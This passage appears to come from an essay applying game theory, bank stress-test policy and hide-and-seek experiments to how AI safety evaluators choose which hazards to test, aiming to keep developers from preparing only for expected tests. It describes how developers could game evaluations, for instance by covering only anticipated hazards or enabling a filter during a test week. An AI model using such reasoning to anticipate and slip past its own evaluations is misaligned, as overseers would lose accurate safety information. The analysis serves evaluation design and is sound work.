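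The proposal also includes several safeguards that resemble a hidden draw. It moved the date for measuring banks' assets from December 31 to September 30, so that the Fed could publish a draft scenario in mid-October without giving banks a chance to prepare for it. Banks with large trading businesses are also tested against a hypothetical sudden market shock. The Fed could previously choose any day in a five-month window for this shock, and the proposal widened the window to a full year, which makes it harder for a bank to look safe only on the test date. Under the final rules, these banks face two such shocks each year, and only the worse result counts.

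These safeguards protect the scenario better than they protect the models. A bank that has studied this year's models can arrange its assets to suit them before next September. The scenario has also become easier to guess, because the proposal provides published guides to the paths of nine domestic variables, up from two.

A more radical way to discourage gaming is to make the results matter less. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, thinks the Fed should stop using its stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese report on the Fed's vote to reform the test. An AI evaluator could similarly run some tests that don't affect release decisions. Developers would have less reason to prepare for them, but a self-interested developer would also have less reason to do the safety work.

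### When secrecy is worth its cost

The Fed's proposal cites *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), which examines when a regulator should reveal its model. In the paper, revealing the model leads banks to game the test, but hiding it can make them avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing.

Suppose a bank can lend to small businesses, which earns it 4 if it passes the regulator's test and loses it 6 if it fails. If the regulator keeps its test model secret and the bank thinks it has an even chance of passing, it would lose an average of 1 by lending, so it doesn't lend. If the regulator publishes the model and the bank sees that it would pass, it lends. But another bank may see from the same model that the test doesn't detect the risk in certain property loans, and buy those loans.

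The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the bank's chance of passing rose to 70%, lending would earn it an average of 1. Leitner and Williams show that an easier test can solve the problem of too little investment, but some disclosure may still be better overall, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage. In the second case, gaming matters less because its results are easy to repair. The best policy may also be to reveal only some models, such as those on one side of a cutoff.

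The same reasoning favours keeping AI tests secret where missing a hazard would be catastrophic, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen. An evaluator could publish more about tests for milder problems, such as bad financial advice. Secrecy has a drawback even for the worst hazards, because a developer that couldn't tell whether its model would pass a biology test might withhold a model that would help medical researchers.

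A random draw with published odds avoids part of this dilemma, because a developer that covers every hazard in the draw knows it will pass. A bank assessed with a secret model can't know this, and neither can an AI developer that doesn't know the pass mark. Publishing the pass mark but hiding the draw would remove much of the developer's fear of failing without revealing which hazard it could neglect.

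### Why AI tests need to change faster

The comparison with banks is weakest on the speed of change. The Fed can base its scenarios on past recessions and its models on decades of lending. AI evaluators have no comparable record of disasters, and new AI models can create hazards that last year's tests didn't cover. Evaluators' methods must change too, for example when models start to carry out long tasks instead of answering single questions.

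The Fed's yearly cycle would be slow for AI. The Fed expects to publish a draft scenario in October, settle the final version by February and release the results in June. A developer might bring out more than one model in those eight months. An evaluator that had to invite comments on every important change would often be testing for old dangers, so Barr's warning about stagnation is more serious for AI than for banks. The Fed acknowledges that its process could delay tests of new risks. Its proposal cites research on how a test became outdated, the one regulators used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government had to rescue in 2008.

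An AI evaluator can publish the parts of its policy that go out of date slowly: the broad hazards, the odds of testing for each, and how it randomly selects among them. It could promise to update these on fixed dates and remain free to change its methods and questions whenever it needed to, without asking anyone first. Developers would share an expectation about how the evaluator chooses tests, even though they couldn't predict the details.

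The law also gives the Fed an advantage, because a large bank can't refuse the test, whereas most AI developers can.

A bank can hide risk temporarily by selling risky assets shortly before the date on which the Fed measures its holdings and buying them back afterwards, so the Fed has to worry about banks knowing that date in advance. An AI developer can also switch on an extra filter for the week of a test, but safety training normally stays in the model. The evaluator therefore has less reason to hide when it will test than to hide which hazard it will test for.

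## What happens when expectations do not match

In the two-hazard example, a developer that is 90% sure the evaluator will choose test A covers only A and expects to average 6. If the evaluator actually chooses by tossing a fair coin, the developer averages 2.

The damage depends on what the evaluator really does.

| Developer's expectation | Evaluator always tests A | Evaluator tosses a fair coin | Evaluator always tests B |
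|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of test A, so it covers only A | Developer earns 7, and B always reaches the public | Developer earns 2, and B reaches the public half the time | Developer earns −3, and the evaluator blocks every model |
| Even chance, so it covers both | Developer earns 4, and no hazard reaches the public | Same | Same |

The public does worst when the evaluator always tests A and the developer is nearly right about it, so matching expectations aren't always good for the public. A developer's mistake is harmful when it is too sure that the evaluator will choose one particular test. If it instead wrongly expects an even draw, it does some unnecessary work, which costs it 3 but protects people from hazard B.

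In the inspection example, too, mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other. If the evaluator tests half of all models but the developer thinks it tests only 20%, the developer skips the safety work. The developer expects to earn 8 but averages 5, and it would have earned 7 by doing the work. The evaluator loses 4.5 per model instead of 0.5. If the evaluator tests 20% but the developer thinks it tests half, the developer does the work and the evaluator loses only 0.2 per model.

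### Why rational players can be wrong

Thinking about what the evaluator wants isn't enough for a developer to avoid these mistakes. The economists Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed this independently. They asked what follows if players are rational and all of them know it, but nobody knows what the others will choose.

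A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will choose. That belief can include only choices that the other player could justify in the same way, through a belief about the first player's justifiable choices, and so on without end.

In the two-hazard example, a developer could defend covering only A by saying that it expects test A because it thinks the evaluator believes only B is covered. The evaluator could believe this if it thought the developer expected test B. The developer would expect test B if it thought the evaluator believed only A was covered. The evaluator could believe that if it thought the developer expected test A, which is where the argument started. Both parties act reasonably at every step, so the developer could repeat this reasoning indefinitely without finding a mistake.

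The same circular reasoning justifies covering only B. A developer that finds both arguments equally convincing will give each test a 50% chance and cover both hazards. The only choice a rational developer would rule out is covering neither hazard, because that earns nothing whatever the evaluator does, while covering both always earns 4.

Bernheim concludes that players reach a Nash equilibrium only if something besides rationality shapes their expectations. An obvious solution can sometimes do this, but only if it is obvious to both sides. He returns to Schelling's puzzle about meeting in New York, where natives tend to choose Grand Central Station and tourists the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, no place is obvious. Similarly, a developer's security engineers might think hacking is the natural thing to test, while an institute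 with many biologists might choose biology.

Missing the equilibrium isn't always bad for the players. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player earns 3 in the only equilibrium, but they would average 3.5 if both abandoned it and were equally good at outguessing each other. The developer in the two-hazard example doesn't gain in this way, because covering one hazard with an even chance of guessing right earns it less than covering both.

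### What the two sides would need to know

In the example with the 90% belief, the evaluator doesn't know what the developer expects, so one of the conditions in Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) is not met. If the evaluator did know, it would realise that the developer had covered only A, and it would run test B instead of tossing a coin. If the developer knew that the evaluator had realised this, it would expect test B and could no longer be 90% sure of test A. The mistaken belief can last only while at least one side doesn't know what the other expects.

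Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem applies even when neither player chooses at random, because they treat a probability as one player's uncertainty about what the other has decided. An institute might have chosen biology months ago, and a 50% probability would then describe only the developer's uncertainty. Evaluators who dislike randomising can therefore still be in equilibrium, but the institute has to know how uncertain the developer is.

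The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two sides can also reach an equilibrium by luck. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players' expectations must be common knowledge, not just known to one another, and their opinions must differ only because their information differs. This matters when several evaluators test the same model. A national institute might skip biology because it expects a private testing group to cover it, while the private group skips it because it expects the institute to. The developer may have a third view of what each of them will do.

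### Thinking one step ahead

People rarely follow a chain of beliefs forever, and level-k models assume that they stop after a few steps. A level-0 player acts on habit or picks whatever stands out. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. Suppose everyone in the two-hazard example imagines an evaluator that tests A out of habit.

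| Level | Player | What it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluator | Nothing in particular | Tests A |
| 1 | Developer | A habitual test for A | Covers A |
| 2 | Evaluator | A developer that has covered A | Tests B |
| 3 | Developer | An evaluator that tests B | Covers B |
| 4 | Evaluator | A developer that has covered B | Tests A |

At level 5 the developer covers A again, and the pattern repeats.

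A developer that thinks further ahead doesn't necessarily do better. If the level-3 developer meets an evaluator that tests A out of habit, the evaluator blocks its model and the developer loses 3, whereas a level-1 developer would have earned 7. To do well, a player has to think exactly one step further ahead than the other, so it needs to know how far ahead the other player thinks as well as what that player wants.

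A developer's doubt about the evaluator's level can make the model safer. If the developer thinks the evaluator is at either level 0 or level 2, and gives each possibility at least a 30% chance, its best choice is to cover both hazards. Standard level-k models exclude such doubt because each player is certain that the other is one level below. Some related models let a player expect a mixture of lower levels.

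### Experiments with hidden prizes

A developer that can cover only three of four hazards, and faces a single test, is playing a game of hide-and-seek with the evaluator. The evaluator wins if it tests the uncovered hazard, and otherwise the developer wins. In the only equilibrium, the developer chooses which hazard to leave uncovered and the evaluator chooses which to test, each at random with equal probability, so the evaluator finds the gap 25% of the time.

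The economist Ariel Rubinstein and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested how people play this kind of game. In the version associated with Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller's *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games* (1997), one player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and another player could open one box. Both knew the rules and the labels, but neither saw the other's choice. In *Fatal Attraction* (2007), Crawford and Iriberri reanalysed this experiment and five similar ones. Some of these used the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, and in some the hidden object was a mine that the other player wanted to avoid.

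| Players | First box (A) | Second box (B) | Third box (A) | Last box (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders, A-B-A-A version | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 seekers, A-B-A-A version | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| 624 hiders, all six versions | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| 560 seekers, all six versions | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |

For the combined figures, Crawford and Iriberri matched up equivalent boxes and swapped the roles in the versions with a mine.

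The third box has no special label and isn't at an end, so it stands out least. Hiders often chose it, and seekers chose it even more often. With the choices in the A-B-A-A version, a randomly chosen seeker would find the prize 32% of the time. A seeker who knew the hiders' habits could have found it 40% of the time by always opening the third box, and a hider who knew the seekers' habits could have cut the risk of discovery to 11% by choosing the last box.

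Rubinstein and his colleagues concluded that their subjects were hardly thinking strategically. Crawford and Iriberri argue that the subjects did think strategically, but only for a few steps. In their model, everyone imagines a naive player who favours the boxes that stand out, especially the ends. A level-1 hider therefore chooses the third box, and a level-2 seeker looks there. A level-2 hider expects seekers to search the ends, so it is equally happy with B or the third box. A level-3 seeker therefore divides its searches between those two boxes.

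An estimated 19% of players are at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4, with nobody at level 0. The share of hiders who choose the third box should then be 19% plus half of 32%, or 35%. The share of seekers who choose it should be 32% plus half of 24%, or 44%. Both are close to the actual figures, and deriving them doesn't require assuming that hiders and seekers think differently.

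A good fit doesn't prove the model right, though, because the researchers could choose what its imaginary naive player finds attractive. Several rival models fitted the combined data slightly better. Crawford and Iriberri answer that most of these rivals did worse than their model when they used each experiment to predict the others.

Later studies give less support to their explanation. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, used four measures of what people find salient, and the model failed to explain behaviour with any of them. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden compared hide-and-seek with games in which players try to make the same choice or different choices. According to *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), they rejected the idea that one naive starting point and one mix of levels could account for all three games. Crawford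 (2018) responded to them in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, but the explanation remains contested. The pattern of choices is better established, since Rubinstein later found much the same pattern in a very large online sample.

These players were responding to an unfamiliar puzzle for the first time. An AI company and a government institute have weeks to plan, can ask a game theorist for advice, and have far more at stake than a small prize, so I would not use the percentages to predict what either will do. But when a hazard is new, both organisations are also responding for the first time, and their staff may share ideas about which hazards are too obvious to neglect. The experiments suggest that such shared ideas can produce predictable mistakes, even among people trying to be unpredictable.

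### Whether repeated testing corrects mistakes

Developers and evaluators often meet more than once, and mistaken expectations should become harder to maintain with more evidence. Suppose the developer that is 90% sure of test A holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen nine tests for A and one for B, and adds each new test to the count. If the evaluator tosses a fair coin and both tests come up equally often, the developer's estimate falls to 70% after ten new tests and 68% after twelve, so it starts to cover both hazards. If the initial belief carried only the weight of a single past test, one test for B would lower the estimate to 45%.

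An experiment by Barry O'Neill, which Crawford and Iriberri also analysed, gives some support to this argument. Fixed pairs of people played the same card game repeatedly and saw the result each time. In equilibrium, each player would play the ace 20% of the time. In the first round, 8% of players in one role and 16% in the other did so, but over all rounds the figures were closer to equilibrium, at 22.0% and 22.6%. However, *Hide and Seek in Arizona* found lasting departures from equilibrium in another repeated game. One was that players' choices were positively correlated from one round to the next, which an opponent can exploit.

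What people learn also depends on how they use the record. Suppose each side in the two-hazard example responds only to the other's last choice. The evaluator starts with test A, and the developer starts by covering A.

| Release | Evaluator tests | Developer covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Model released with B uncovered |
| 2 | B | A | Model blocked |
| 3 | B | B | Model released with A uncovered |
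| 4 | A | B | Model blocked |

The fifth release is like the first, and the cycle continues. The developer averages 2, the same as it earned when it was wrong about the coin. It has plenty of experience but considers only the latest test. If it looked at the whole record, it would see that the two tests were equally common, and it would cover both hazards.

Bernheim's deeper objection is that players who know they will meet again are playing a new and larger game, in which today's choice can influence tomorrow's. An evaluator might run test A several times, wait for the developer to stop covering B, and then switch to B. The developer would be unprepared because it had relied on counting the evaluator's past choices. So repeated play need not lead to the equilibrium of a single round.

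For AI, the more practical difficulty is that past tests soon become a poor guide to which tests will be chosen next. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and an institute may lose its only biologist or get a new director with different priorities. A developer would be right to give less weight to tests from before such a change, but it then has less evidence for predicting what the institute will test.

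A developer that relies on only a few recent tests can often neglect a hazard. Suppose the evaluator chooses between two hazards by tossing a fair coin, while the developer predicts the next test from the last five, after starting its count at one for each hazard. If four or five of those tests were for the same hazard, the developer will expect that test more than 70% of the time and neglect the other hazard. This happens 12 times out of 32, so the developer would leave a gap before more than a third of its releases, however long it had worked with the evaluator. If it counted the last 20 tests instead, it would leave a gap only about 4% of the time.

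### Choosing without knowing what the other side expects

If neither reasoning nor experience reliably aligns the expectations of developers and evaluators, each side can look for tests that work reasonably well even when it is wrong about what the other will choose.

The developer could prepare for the worst by choosing the option with the best worst-case result. Covering only one hazard loses 3 if the evaluator runs the other test, covering neither earns nothing, and covering both earns 4 whichever test the evaluator runs. A cautious developer will therefore cover both without needing to predict the evaluator's choice. This caution protects the public only while safety work is cheap. If each hazard costs 6 to cover, the cautious developer gives up the release.

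An evaluator that plans for the worst case can choose badly. Suppose again that releasing hazard A would cause 80 units of harm and releasing hazard B would cause 20. An evaluator that doesn't know which hazard the developer has neglected might set its odds of testing each one so that the average harm is the same either way. If it tests A with probability *p*, the average harm is 20*p* when the developer has covered only A and 80(1 − *p*) when the developer has covered only B. Both equal 16 when *p* is 0.8.

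But a developer that knows these odds will cover only A, because test A is more than 70% likely. The cautious policy then causes the harm of 16 that it was meant to limit. If the evaluator tested A 65% of the time instead, an informed developer would cover both hazards and cause no harm. With that policy, however, a badly misinformed developer might cover only B, and the average harm would then be 28. Which policy is better depends on how confident the evaluator is that the developer understands the odds and responds to them.

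An even draw gives the evaluator the most room for error about the developer. The developer will still cover both hazards if its estimate is off by almost 20 percentage points in either direction. With a 65% chance of test A, the developer drops B if it overestimates that chance by just over five points. The even draw also works at higher costs, as long as each hazard costs less than 5 to cover, whereas the 65% draw fails once the cost rises above 3.5.

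Another approach is to assume the worst only when the theory allows more than one outcome. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays benefits and can't afford to check every claim. The agency commits to auditing each type of claim with a certain probability, and claimants see these probabilities before deciding whether to lie. If a policy allows several equilibria, the agency assumes that claimants will settle on the one that is worst for it. This is known as pessimistic selection.

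In their example, half of the claimants are entitled to 1 and the other half to 2. Someone who is entitled to 1 but claims 2 has to pay a penalty of 4 if the agency audits the claim. When the agency audits a quarter of the larger claims, lying pays exactly as well as honesty:

2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1

A pessimistic agency must assume that everyone who could gain by lying will lie, which leaves it with a payoff of 0.25. If it audits just over a quarter, honesty becomes the better choice, and the agency's payoff jumps to almost 1.875. For the same reason, the evaluator in the inspection example should promise to test 31% of models rather than exactly 30%, and the one in the two-hazard example should keep the chance of test A just below 70%.

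Das and colleagues also consider an agency that doesn't know how many claimants are entitled to each amount, when the proportions can change every round. They give a learning method whose average result approaches that of the best fixed policy. The guaranteed limit on its average shortfall from that policy halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. This is encouraging for an evaluator facing a changing mix of developers. However, the method requires all the payments and penalties to be known in advance and to stay the same throughout, and a new kind of hazard would change them.

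Pessimistic selection protects against ties being broken unfavorably, but not against mistaken beliefs, because the claimants in the model always know the audit rates. Real developers might not know how often models are tested. If developers in the inspection example could underestimate the testing rate by as much as ten percentage points, a promise to test 31% of models would fail, because some developers would think the rate was 21% and skip the safety work. The evaluator would have to test just over 40%, which would cost it an extra 0.1 per model.
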